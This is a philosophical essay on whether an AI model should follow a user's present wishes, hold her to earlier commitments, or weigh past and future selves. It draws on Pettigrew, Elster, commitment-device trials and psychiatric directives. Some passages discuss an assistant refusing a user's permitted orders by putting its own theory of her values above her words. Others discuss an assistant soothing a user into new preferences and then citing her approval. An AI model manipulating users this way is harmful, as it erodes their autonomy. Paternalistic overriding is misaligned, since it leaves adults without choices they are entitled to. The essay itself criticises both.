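Pettigrew illustrates the usual pattern of temptation with social media. At 1 pm he wants to log on for five minutes. At 1.05, once online, he would rather stay for thirty, and by 1.31 he again thinks five would have been best. His preference changes briefly, in one setting, and then changes back. Pettigrew observes that people are quick to side with the earlier preference in such cases, but much less so when the change lasts, as when someone becomes a parent and comes to value family life over their previous life.

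A defender of present values can accept all this. If Alice is only giving in to a craving, her present values still include the one the burger violates, so the objection counts against the cruder rule of obeying every request. The assistant can also use her history, as long as it treats that history as evidence of what she values now and not as an order. If Alice has written on each of the last three Saturdays that she wished she had not ordered the night before, that is much stronger evidence than an instruction from long ago that she has never mentioned since.

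Often the assistant still won't know whether Alice's values have changed or she is having a lapse, so it has to compare the two possible mistakes. If it orders and this was a lapse, Alice has eaten a burger. If it refuses and her values had changed, software has overruled an adult about her own dinner, and may keep doing so. For a single meal, ordering is clearly the better risk. The comparison changes when someone asks at two in the morning to move their savings to a betting account, because a mistaken transfer is hard to undo.

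Repetition is a more serious difficulty. Each order looks harmless alone, but fifty-two small lapses a year would ruin the diet. Alice may value a pattern, such as eating fast food no more than once a month. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the standard kind of reward function, which scores each moment separately, can't represent preferences that extend over time in this way. An assistant that follows her present values would have to keep track of how often she orders fast food.

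### What she says, does or would endorse

"Present values" can also mean several things at the same moment. Alice's stated preferences are the ones she reports, her revealed preferences are the ones inferred from her choices, and her endorsed preferences are the ones she would stand by on reflection or would prefer to have. She might say she wants to eat well, order a burger on four Fridays out of five, and wish she wanted burgers less.

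AI researchers often infer preferences from choices, using a model called Boltzmann rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give its formula as P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]), where P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice *c*, E[U(c)] is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing what is best for them. If Alice can choose only a burger or a salad, and she picks the burger four times as often, its utility in the model is higher by ln 4/β, or about 1.39/β. For any positive β, researchers using the model would infer that she prefers burgers.

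The model assumes that any mistakes are random, so it treats a craving that returns every Friday as a preference. A more realistic model could include typical human errors. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't show which errors a person makes, even if one favours simpler explanations. For example, Alice's orders could mean that she loves burgers or that she reliably chooses what she wants least.

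Going by what Alice says avoids some of this trouble, because she can say that Friday's order was a mistake. But she may say one thing on Sunday and another on Friday, and people often describe themselves as they would like to be. These problems seem to favour going by what she would endorse. Pettigrew raises two problems with that approach, using the case of someone deciding whether to adopt a child. First, the would-be parent's views about which preferences are worth having will probably change along with the preferences, so we would still have to decide which self to ask. Second, it is unclear why preferences about preferences should take priority. Alice could resolve her conflict by wanting fewer burgers, or by no longer minding that she wants them.

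An assistant also can't observe what Alice would endorse, so it has to guess. If it may set aside what she says in favour of its own theory of what she would say on reflection, it can refuse her almost anything while claiming to act on her behalf. The safest version of the view therefore defers to what Alice says now about her values, including about her own lapses, and treats her orders and old instructions as evidence of what she means. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and align the system with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with the user's preferences. A good human assistant would probably place the order too, though one who had worked for Alice for years might show some surprise.

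This version works well when the doctor gives the all-clear, or when Alice decides after months of thought that the diet isn't worth it. It works much less well when her assistant has soothed her into eating badly. Her stated, revealed and endorsed preferences then all agree, and we can't tell from them that the assistant caused the agreement.

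## The case for holding users to earlier commitments

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. When he hears the song, he signals to the crew to untie him, and they add more rope. They release him once the ship is out of earshot.

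Alice's first instruction asked her assistant to act like Ulysses's crew, who ignored his pleas from the mast because he had told them beforehand which requests to ignore. A defender of present values could say that Ulysses never stopped wanting to live, so his pleas were only a lapse and the crew served his present values by ignoring them. But the crew could rely on his earlier instruction instead of working out what he valued while he struggled. An assistant usually has less to go on when it tries to tell a lapse from a change of mind.

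Ulysses used precommitment, which means arranging in advance that it will be hard or impossible to act otherwise later. The political theorist Jon Elster and the economist Thomas Schelling made it a subject of study in the late 1970s. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster argues that "sometimes less is more", even though it normally makes no sense to give up an option that one can decline to use. If Alice foresees that she will want a burger for a few hours on Friday and regret eating it on Saturday, and she doubts that she will resist, she can do better by making the burger harder to get.

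Schelling was especially interested in people who ask others to refuse their later requests. In one of his cases, a woman asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during childbirth even if she demands it. He saw that such requests put the helper in a difficult position, and that a promise to oneself is a poor substitute because the person who made it can cancel it. Alice needs someone else to hold her to her word, and an assistant that handles her food orders is well placed to do it.

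Elster later became more doubtful, mainly about politics. He had once treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he argued that the people who write them mostly bind others, such as opponents and later generations. They also tend to write in times of crisis, when emotions are strong. Both doubts can also apply to a single person's commitments. If Alice wrote her instruction on the night of a frightening blood test, her earlier self may have been the agitated one. And the longer the instruction stays in force, the more it resembles a rule imposed on somebody else. By the end of the book, Elster says he still has nothing like a systematic account of when constraints are a good idea.

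### Why the craving comes back

Economists explain regular reversals like Alice's by the way people discount delayed rewards. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of

V = A / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a burger is worth 6 to Alice at the moment she eats it, and having a salad instead is worth 10, which she gets a day later by feeling better. On Monday evening, four days before the meal, the burger is worth 6/5 = 1.2 and the salad 10/6, or about 1.7, so she plans to have the salad. On Friday evening the burger is worth 6 and the salad 10/2 = 5, so she wants the burger. The two are level half a day before dinner, and any instruction she gives earlier than that will favour the salad.

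Her preference would not reverse if she discounted by the same percentage for each day of delay. As both rewards drew closer, their values would rise in the same proportion, so she would still prefer on Friday whichever one she preferred on Monday. A simpler model, present bias, produces a reversal by giving extra weight to immediate rewards and treating all later dates much more evenly.

The formula predicts when Alice's preference will change, but it does not show that her preference on Monday is the right one. As in Pettigrew's example of the half-hour on social media, the case for siding with the earlier preference depends on her returning to it afterwards.

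### Reasons not to reconsider

People also stick to decisions without external constraints. Paglieri, in *Ulysses' will*, counts such constraints as a form of self-control but not of willpower. The philosophers Michael Bratman and Richard Holton have tried to explain how a decision alone can give someone a reason to stick to it.

Bratman argues that because people have limited time and attention, a plan is useful only if they don't reopen it whenever something else looks attractive. This gives them a general reason to keep their plans fairly stable. For temptation, he adds a test based on regret. In one of his examples, a pianist performs every night, and a friend offers him good wine over dinner beforehand. At the table he would rather drink it, but he knows that by the end of the evening he would be glad to have refused and sorry if he had not. Bratman thinks this expected regret can make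 it rational to stick to the plan.

Holton defines a resolution as a decision a person makes to withstand desires they expect to have later. He takes weakness of will to be giving up a resolution too readily, which is different from acting against one's own judgement. Temptation often changes the person's judgement as well. By Friday evening Alice may sincerely believe that one burger will do no harm, and if she reconsiders then, her craving will already have altered her judgement. Holton concludes that it can be rational to have a habit of not reconsidering at such moments. But a person should reconsider if circumstances have changed so much that the resolution no longer serves its purpose, for example if Alice's doctor has given her the all-clear.

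Holton argues that Alice's habit is rational because of how it works over many Fridays, even if on a given Friday she thinks the burger is the better choice. It is odd to call her rational for refusing it then, and this can look like advice to ignore one's own reasons. But on Holton's account she keeps to the habit by not reconsidering the question, so she doesn't argue herself out of anything.

Both accounts are about what Alice has reason to do, so justifying a refusal by her assistant takes a further argument. They do support milder help, such as not showing her burger offers at seven on a Friday. Under Bratman's test, Alice has a reason to keep her commitment only if she will later be glad she did, and someone whose values have changed for good will not be.

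### Trials of commitment devices

Ordinary people may know themselves less well than Ulysses, who knew exactly what would tempt him and how strong the ropes had to be. Economists have tested this in several trials, many in the Philippines.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a rural bank and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had set. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so it added only the restriction. Of those offered the account, 28 per cent opened one. After a year, savings had risen 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group, a difference of 411 pesos, or about $8. Women who gave impatient answers about the near future and patient ones about the distant future were more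 likely to sign up. This suggests that some people know their preferences will reverse, because people whose answers were just noise would have no reason to want a restriction.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes an experiment in which the same bank offered smokers a six-month contract. Smokers who signed paid their own money into an account and lost it to charity unless they passed a urine test for nicotine at the end. Only 11 per cent signed. Yet at a surprise test a year after the start, when no money was at stake, smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, of whom roughly 9 to 15 per cent had quit. A temporary commitment can therefore have effects that outlast it. But 66 per cent of those who signed failed to quit and lost their deposits.

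John (2018) studied such failures more closely in *When Commitment Fails*. She surveyed 913 people in low-income areas and offered a random half of them an account with fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits and a penalty, which they set themselves, for falling behind. The offer raised average savings by 429 pesos, but 55 per cent of those who opened an account defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came straight after opening, so most of those people gained nothing.

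John's explanation is that many people know they have a self-control problem but underestimate it, so they choose a penalty that is too small. The same could happen to Alice. Suppose she agrees to a fine that she pays immediately whenever she orders a burger. With the numbers above, the burger beats the salad by 6 to 5 on Friday, so the fine has to cost her more than 1. If she thinks her k is only 0.8, she expects the salad to be worth about 5.6 and decides a fine of 0.5 will be enough. On Friday the burger minus the fine is still worth 5.5, so she eats the burger, pays the fine, and ends up worse off than if she had made no commitment. John's data fit this account. By her measures, people who were more aware of their self-control problems were less likely to sign up, but those of them who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

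She also reviewed other trials and found that success rates were commonly well below half. In one sample of people who bet money on losing weight, only 20 per cent won. *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (Branch and Mosenkis, 2022) discusses an exception in which Indian workers chose a daily output target, took a pay cut if they missed it, and met it 97 per cent of the time. The workers seem to have used the targets to maintain output they could already achieve. If commitments work the same way for diets, Alice would do better to commit to the one burger a month she already manages than to none.

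An assistant that only refuses requests doesn't fine Alice, so a badly chosen commitment would cost her less than it cost John's savers. Its refusal would also restrain her less than a locked account would, because she could still phone the restaurant herself.

### Software that enforces a user's limits

Designers of apps that limit screen time have struggled to decide how strict to be. Apple's Screen Time lets users dismiss a limit they have set, while the program Freedom can block websites with no override. Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, but they frustrate people, who may abandon them.

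*SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) tested a compromise with 46 American YouTube users who wanted to change their habits. Each spent a week with an app that opened on recommendations, a week with one that opened on a search bar, and then a week with one that let them switch between the two. After sessions, they rated how well the app had supported their goals on a scale from 1 to 7. The median scores were 4.3 for recommendations, 4.8 for search and 5.3 for the switchable version. The difference between the search and switchable versions could be due to chance, although users were significantly more satisfied with the switchable one.

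Everyone used the switchable version last, so some of its lead may come from practice with the app. The recommendations were also not personalised, which probably made them less tempting than YouTube's own. Users could switch freely and did so a median of 8.5 times in the week, so this was hardly precommitment. Lukoff and colleagues think the switchable version worked because users could start a session without seeing the distractions. Alice's assistant could do something similar by leaving burger restaurants out of its dinner suggestions unless she asked for them.

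### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

The closest real counterpart to Ulysses's orders is the self-binding directive, in which a person with a recurring mental illness consents, while well, to treatment in a later crisis and tells clinicians to give it even if the person refuses it then. These directives suit bipolar disorder because severe episodes recur and often leave people unable to make treatment decisions until they recover.

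The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) explains that the law now requires the person to be at least 16 and to write the directive with the professional treating them. An independent physician must confirm that they have the capacity to do so. The directive must state when treatment should start, what it should be, the longest it may last, and when it must stop. German law does not let people authorise forced treatment on their own terms. In England and Wales, a directive can request an assessment and inform it, but two doctors and a social worker must still agree that admission is necessary.

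Few Dutch patients have written a self-binding directive, and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. Legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, a serious drawback for a document meant to allow early treatment. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) reports that the law that took effect in 2020 increased the paperwork. Still, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) found that people with experience of directives mostly valued them. One patient said they never became dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory admission, so only the directive made early help possible. A policy expert said that just having a directive was enough to keep some people in treatment voluntarily.

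*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) is the largest survey of patients' views. Of 932 British people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought self-binding was a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against it. Among supporters who explained their answer, 89 per cent said that illness distorted their thinking. One, who already gave staff permission to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Of the opponents who gave reasons, 40 per cent said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. One person enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state, and expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway. Others feared that they would change their minds while well and forget to update the document. Only about 6 per cent of the people on a charity's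 mailing list completed the survey, so the 77 per cent may not hold for patients in general.

These results support the idea that people can want others to overrule them and can see this as a gain in control. They give less direct support for Alice's assistant holding her to her commitment. Most respondents assumed that a directive would apply only when they had lost the capacity to decide, and Alice does not lose that capacity when she is hungry. Her commitment therefore needs to be much easier to escape than a psychiatric directive.

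### When the change lasts

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is fairly easy in the *Odyssey*, because the Sirens' song changes what Ulysses wants and its effect ends once he is out of earshot. But suppose that a month later, far from the island, he calmly explained that he no longer cared about going home and wanted to live somewhere else. If the crew tied him up again because of his old orders, they would be kidnapping him.

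The main objection to holding users to earlier commitments is that a commitment meant to guard against a passing temptation can wrongly bind someone who has changed their mind for good, perhaps for years. People who underestimate how much they will change are also likely to overlook this risk. Philosophers disagree about whether an earlier self ever has authority in such cases. Examples include Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who asks his wife to hold him to his youthful ideals, and advance directives for people with dementia, which Ronald Dworkin defends. An assistant can mostly avoid this dispute for everyday commitments if the user agrees to suitable terms when making them.

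### Terms for a commitment

Alice's original instruction to refuse unhealthy food, if read literally, covers her birthday cake and the pizza she orders for her nephew. A narrower version would cover only fast food she orders for herself on Friday and Saturday evenings, when she expects to be tempted. The assistant would still give her a restaurant's phone number and order whatever she liked on a Tuesday. The narrower version limits the harm if her values have changed, and the assistant doesn't have to decide what counts as unhealthy.

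An expiry date stops forgotten commitments from continuing indefinitely. If Alice's commitment lasts three months, the assistant can ask her at the end whether she wants another three, preferably when she is relaxed and has eaten. If she has lost interest, it lapses without any argument. This also answers Pettigrew's worry about letting a person's past control their whole life. Three months may be long enough to change a habit, since the smokers' contract lasted only six and its effects were still measurable six months later.

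A waiting period is the most useful term to include in a commitment, because it separates cravings from changes of mind without requiring the assistant to judge which it is facing. Suppose the assistant agrees to order a burger only if Alice asks a day ahead, so that on Friday evening she is choosing Saturday's dinner. With the earlier numbers, the burger is a day away and worth 3, while the salad's benefit is two days away and worth about 3.3, so she no longer wants the burger. If her values have changed and the health benefit is worth only 5 to her before discounting, the salad is worth about 1.7 on Friday, so she still orders the burger and gets it a day late.

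When a user asks to end a whole commitment, the assistant should choose carefully when to check again, because cravings can return. If Alice asks to end her diet at seven on Friday, she will be hungry again 24 hours later, so Sunday morning would be a better time to check. A longer wait would filter out longer moods but would also delay someone who has really changed. Waiting doesn't help if the assistant's own reassurance changed her mind, because on Sunday she will calmly confirm that she doesn't care about the diet.

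Finally, Alice can state in advance what would end the commitment at once. The savers in the trial by Ashraf and colleagues could withdraw early with a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate, or proof that they had moved away, and none of them did so in the first six months. For Alice, the obvious condition is the doctor's all-clear. The assistant could take her word for it, since lying to get a burger takes more deliberate effort than giving in, but it might reasonably ask for proof if the commitment protected her savings. It should not accept a clever argument at seven on a Friday, for the reason Holton gives.

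Alice's full instruction might read: "Until 30 June, don't order fast food for me on Friday or Saturday evenings. If I ask to end this, check with me on Sunday morning and do what I say then. Stop at once if I tell you my doctor has cleared me." If she had changed her mind for good, she would miss at most two evenings of burger orders, a small loss given that the commitment would otherwise fail on the first Friday.

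Adding more terms to a commitment would not always improve it. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) argues that too many detailed rules about psychiatric self-binding threaten the patient empowerment that self-binding is meant to achieve, and someone planning her dinners will tolerate far less paperwork than a psychiatric patient. The assistant could draft the terms, but Alice should propose the commitment herself. Patients and clinicians told Scholten and colleagues that they worried about others pressuring a person who is writing a directive, and a company that sells diet plans would have a similar motive to steer Alice.

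Current products would also need changes, such as a delay before Alice can delete a saved memory that holds her instruction. Even with good tools, many people will not make commitments. In the trials, 72 per cent of the bank clients and 89 per cent of the smokers declined the offer. If assistant users are similar, most will leave only a record of what they used to want, with no instruction about what to do if their wants change.

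## The case for weighing past, present and future selves

An assistant could also weigh the record of what Alice used to want alongside what she wants now and what she is likely to want later. Her present wish would probably count for more than her old one. Philosophers have developed this idea mainly for large decisions, such as whether to have a child, because such decisions can change the values a person later uses to judge them.

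### Choices that change the chooser

Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. She borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has learned everything about the physics and biology of colour while living in a black-and-white room. Until Mary leaves the room, she doesn't know what it is like to see red, and Paul adds that she can't know whether she will find it joyous or frightening. Someone without children is in the same position because nothing they have experienced is similar enough to parenthood to extrapolate from.

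Under standard decision theory, people should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Rough values are good enough, but Paul thinks a prospective parent can't assign even a rough value to the experience of having a child. Because that experience might be extremely good or extremely bad, it could outweigh everything the person does know, such as how much they want to pass on their genes.

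Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if having it is the only way to learn what it is like, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be the person who has it, for example by replacing their core preferences. Becoming a parent is usually both, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives first love as another example. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they have learned something they could not have learned otherwise.

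Critics reply that one can estimate how good an experience will be without knowing how it feels, for example by asking people who have had it. Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their happiness after transformative events about as often as after other events. Reuter and Messerli point out that the feel of parenthood is only one consideration. Suppose it makes up 25 per cent of a decision, a partner's wishes 40 per cent and money 35 per cent. If the partner wants a child and money favours neither side, having a child scores at least 0.575 out of 1, however bad it feels. Paul and two colleagues object that people may give the feel of an experience too little weight because they find it hard to evaluate.

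These replies reduce the problem of ignorance. But someone who knew exactly how she would feel as a parent would still have to decide whether to follow her current values or the ones she would have then.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that she should go by both. He treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times. The present self is like a chief executive, who decides for the whole group until the next self takes over. She should choose the option *a* with the highest value of

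V(a) = Σₛ P(s‖a) Σᵢ αₛᵢ Uₛᵢ(a, wₛ).

Here *s* is a state, or one way her life might go, including both what happens in the world, wₛ, and what she values at each time. P(s‖a) is how likely she now thinks that state is if she chooses *a*. The letter *i* numbers her selves, and Uₛᵢ(a, wₛ) is how much self *i* in that state values having chosen *a* and living in the resulting world. The weight αₛᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how much that self counts, and the weights in each state add up to 1. The inner sum therefore gives the average value of one possible life to the selves who live it, and the outer sum averages over the lives she might have. Only values need to be averaged across selves. For beliefs, Pettigrew uses the present self's, which already take into account what she learned earlier.

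In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She would find police work frustrating now, but she knows that recruits tend to become more conformist, and she would probably come to like it. Suppose Alice has a similar choice between staying at the library where she works and becoming a restaurant critic. The numbers below are invented.

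| Self | Value of becoming a critic | Value of staying | Weight, cautious | Weight, forward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past Alice, who began the diet | 2 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Present Alice | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Future Alice | 10 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the 10 comes from an Alice who has become a critic and learned to love the life, and the 6 comes from an Alice who has stayed at the library and kept her old values. With the cautious weights, becoming a critic scores 0.2 + 2.4 + 3 = 5.6 and staying scores 6, so she should stay. With the forward-looking weights, becoming a critic scores 0.2 + 1.6 + 5 = 6.8, so she should take the job. If past Alice's weight stays at 0.1, taking the job becomes the better choice when future Alice's weight rises above about 0.37.

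The example so far assumes that Alice is certain her values will change. If she instead thinks there is an even chance that they will change and an even chance that she will still value the critic's life at 4, the forward-looking score falls to 5.3 and she should stay. Pettigrew thus treats not knowing one's future values as ordinary uncertainty about which state of the world will come about.

### Rival rules for big decisions

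The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices like this "big decisions". One approach that draws on her work is to ask which preferences one would prefer to have. Alice would consider whether she wants to be someone who loves restaurants, not just whether she would enjoy the job. This seems closer to how people think about having children or emigrating. But her view of who she wants to be may change along with her other preferences, as with endorsed preferences.

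Isaacs defends the simpler rule that people should just maximise expected value as they judge it now. Under this rule, Alice would stay at the library. Its defenders can say that her present preferences already include concern for her later self, so counting that self separately would count her twice. This is plausible for most people most of the time, but it fails when someone is hostile to the person they will become. Under Isaacs's rule, a man who despises idleness makes no mistake if he saves less for his pension so that his retired self can't afford to spend his days fishing.

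The opposite rule is to do whatever one will be glad to have done. Pettigrew tests it with the case of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. Yet if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, because waiting would have produced a different child. Later approval therefore can't justify conceiving now. On the weighted sum, Deborah's future selves are equally satisfied either way, so her present preference for a child without the illness makes waiting the better choice.

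The weighted sum handles both the pension saver's case and Deborah's, which is a good reason to prefer it to rules based on only one self. But it requires more information than those rules do, including the weights.

### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew argues against requiring equal weights for past, present and future selves, even though they look neutral. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either work for a modest reform, which she would value at 2 throughout her life, or learn to like things as they are. Her past and present selves value the unreformed society at 1, but her adapted self would value it at 5. With equal weights, adapting scores 7/3, or about 2.3, compared with 2 for the reform, so she should learn to like the oppression. Pettigrew finds this monstrous, and he thinks that even in harmless cases, people who give up their values so easily might seem to have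 sold out.

He suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values, at least on matters relevant to the choice. Psychological connectedness, such as shared memories, and gratitude for past sacrifices can also affect the weights. He finds few strict rules beyond this. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the Open for Debate blog, he says that duties to other selves leave "a lot of wiggle room".

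Alice can accept that freedom when she makes her own decisions, just as she can decide how much to give to charity. But an assistant needs numerical weights. If its developer supplies them, the developer may in effect have chosen Alice's career, since moving 0.2 from her present self to her future self was enough to reverse the answer. If Alice supplies them, her present self decides how much her past and future selves count. The method is then much closer to following her present values than it first appears, though using it still reminds her to consider those other selves.

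### Comparing one self's scale with another's

The sum also assumes that a 10 from the critic means the same as a 10 from the librarian. Utilities, like temperatures, can be measured on different scales, and averaging Celsius readings with Fahrenheit ones would give a meaningless result. If the critic's numbers were twice as large as the librarian's for the same strength of feeling, her 10 would be a 5 on Alice's present scale. The forward-looking score would then fall to 4.3, and Alice should stay.

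Scoring every self's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1 would let Alice raise the value of a lemon ice cream merely by imagining a more horrible worst outcome. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that people compare scales by imagining themselves in each other's position, but Paul's argument suggests that this is hardest in the cases that matter here.

Pettigrew's own solution compares differences in how much a person likes various outcomes. After taking the job, Alice might judge that her liking for a critic's life has grown by as much as she used to prefer one outcome to another, such as a critic's life with chocolate ice cream to one with vanilla. Two suitable judgements of this kind are enough to put both selves on one scale. This seems possible in principle, but only the later Alice can make the comparison from experience, and she has to remember how strongly she once felt. An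 assistant's old records could help her remember, though people rarely tell a chatbot how much more they like one thing than another. In everyday use, the numbers would be guesses, and an assistant should not act on a small difference between them.

### When the weights change

Once Alice is a critic, the critic is her present self. If she also gives extra weight to her present self, the critic's values now count for more than they did when she was deciding, and she may reverse plans she made earlier using the same rule. Such reversals can leave a person worse off. In Pettigrew's example, someone who would receive a block of chocolate on each of two dates swaps this plan for another and, after her weights have shifted, swaps that plan for a third. Each swap looks like an improvement when she makes it, but she ends up with less than a block on each date.

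Fixed weights would prevent this exploitation. But Pettigrew thinks that equal weights are the only principled fixed ones, and that a person bound by them might feel alienated from her own decisions. He concludes that someone can be exploitable without being irrational. Similarly, a company can lose money when each new chief executive undoes the last one's deals, even if each had sensible reasons.

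His reply works better for people than for assistants. People rarely recalculate their whole lives, partly because it is tiring. An assistant could do it every month, and might help Alice sell her flat in March and buy it back in June. The weighted sum gives the assistant no reason to leave settled plans alone, so it would need another source for one, such as Bratman's argument for not reopening them.

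### Why a past self should count

Pettigrew rejects the view that past values should always have zero weight, even though a past self, unlike a future one, won't live with the results of a choice. In an example he takes from Parfit and James Griffin, Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, but Pettigrew doesn't take this as evidence that past values count, because he thinks Bill still holds those values and is merely tempted to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, who converts after standing for days before Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. She has really changed, and it seems fine for her to call a priest. On this view, Alice's Friday cravings are not a new self whose values should be weighed, so the weighted sum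 is of little use for lapses.

Pettigrew's positive argument is about gratitude. In one example, Roshni's grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going, and it seems reasonable for her to let her late grandmother's wish tip the balance. In another, Blandine spent years preparing for a career in music, and studied hard at school so that she could also earn a living in other ways. She then lost interest in music and wanted to study physics. Her earlier self's work won her the university place, so Pettigrew thinks she is allowed to give that self's wishes some weight, and perhaps even owes that self this consideration.

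The grandmother died still wanting Roshni to go, whereas Blandine changed her mind. Pettigrew replies that the earlier Blandine, considered as a separate member of the group, never changed her mind either. This reply is open to Kauppinen's objection to Dorsey, that one can't treat the selves as separate people when it suits the argument and as one person when it doesn't. Pettigrew's position is more consistent than Dorsey's because he views a person as a group, but readers who don't share that view have little reason to accept the debt.

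Debts of this kind also face an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that nobody may throw a book into your house and then demand payment for it. Part of Pettigrew's reply is that a benefit can create an obligation that nobody may enforce. That may be enough for Blandine, who is deciding for herself, but it doesn't entitle an assistant to enforce such an obligation by refusing Alice's requests. At most, the assistant could remind her of the two years she spent bringing her blood pressure down and let her decide how much they should count.

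### An assistant that chooses its own judges

Pettigrew designed the weighted sum for people deciding about their own lives. If Alice becomes a critic, she chooses to turn into someone who will approve of the choice, and she is entitled to do that. It is less clear that anyone else may make that choice for her. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) lists, as a question for further thought, whether it is wrong to cause someone else to have a transformative experience or to try to prevent one.

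Pettigrew (2022) examines a close parallel in *Nudging for changing selves*. A nudge steers people by changing how their options appear without removing any. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and time to reflect. Paul and Sunstein later noticed a flaw in this test. Suppose a government nudges a contentedly childless man into adopting. He bonds with the child and sincerely approves, so the nudge passes, but only because it changed the values he judges it by. Also requiring his approval beforehand would rule out this nudge. Pettigrew argues that the amended test fails in other cases, and he bases an alternative on the weighted sum.

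The weighted sum does better than later approval alone because it also counts the selves from before the change. But different options lead to different future selves, and the rule favors options whose future selves are pleased with what they get. Pettigrew accepts this and illustrates it with two imaginary pills. One makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less. You can take the first pill and eat sorbet, or take the second and eat chocolate ice cream. Either way, you will prefer chocolate to sorbet, but the first option is obviously better because you will love what you eat.

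That is sensible advice about dessert, but the same reasoning can favour soothing Alice into eating badly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all her selves value encouragement to eat well at 5. Her past and present selves value being soothed at 2, and the contented self that soothing would produce values it at 12. With equal weights, soothing scores about 5.3 and encouragement scores 5. If the contented self's weight drops to 0.2 because her values are so different, and the other two get 0.4 each, soothing scores only 4. But if the assistant could make her so contented that she valued being soothed at 20, the score would rise to 5.6, again higher than encouragement.

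Pettigrew partly answers this. He expects a future self with more extreme values to get less weight because she is further from the present one, so that the two effects balance. They balance only if the weight falls quickly enough. If it halves each time the contented Alice's satisfaction doubles, soothing never reaches 5 in this example. If it falls much more slowly, Alice's future preference prevails once she is contented enough.

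A daily assistant could also avoid the penalty by changing Alice gradually. Each week, the next week's Alice will have almost the same values as the current one, so she gets nearly full weight. After a year, these small steps could produce someone whose values the original Alice would have given almost no weight, even if the assistant never planned that result.

Measuring the distance from Alice's values a year ago would catch this gradual change. But it would also count against changes she had made herself, for example by taking up running and finding that she loved it. To treat the two differently, an assistant would need to know which changes it had caused.

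## The case for discounting changes the assistant caused

Alice's assistant soothed her worries about her health until she preferred being soothed to being encouraged to eat well. If someone asks its developers why it still soothes her, they can truthfully say that she wants it to. But they could say the same if it had taught her to want ten hours of television a day. A system that can change what people want can get them to approve of almost anything it does, so their approval isn't evidence that its influence was good. The argument for discounting induced changes is that a preference a system produced in a user can't justify the system in acting on it, because otherwise any influence could be justified by the preference it produced.

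The argument restricts only the assistant. Alice's brother had no part in soothing her, so he can take her out for a burger simply because she wants one. English law treats gifts similarly. If a carer abuses a patient's trust to obtain a gift, the carer can't keep it merely by showing that the patient wanted to give it. But once the patient is free of the carer's influence, she may decide to let the carer keep it.

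The argument is also stronger against soothing Alice than against ordering her the burger. An assistant that starts to soothe her because she will later be content is relying on approval that it will produce itself. If she already likes burgers and asks for one, refusing would deprive her of a dinner she would enjoy, however she came to like them.

### From sour grapes to recommender systems

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discussed preferences that mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, tells himself they are sour, and stops wanting them. Elster called this an adaptive preference, because the fox's belief that he can't have the grapes explains it better than any quality of the grapes does. If we judged the fox's life only by whether he gets what he wants, we would conclude that he had lost nothing.

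Elster thought that adaptive preferences undermine a person's autonomy, but that character planning, in which people knowingly train themselves to want what they can get, does not. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of this distinction in Elster's book and argues that none of them works. For example, forming unconsciously can't alone be what makes adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, because hunger also forms unconsciously, and nobody loses autonomy by eating when hungry.

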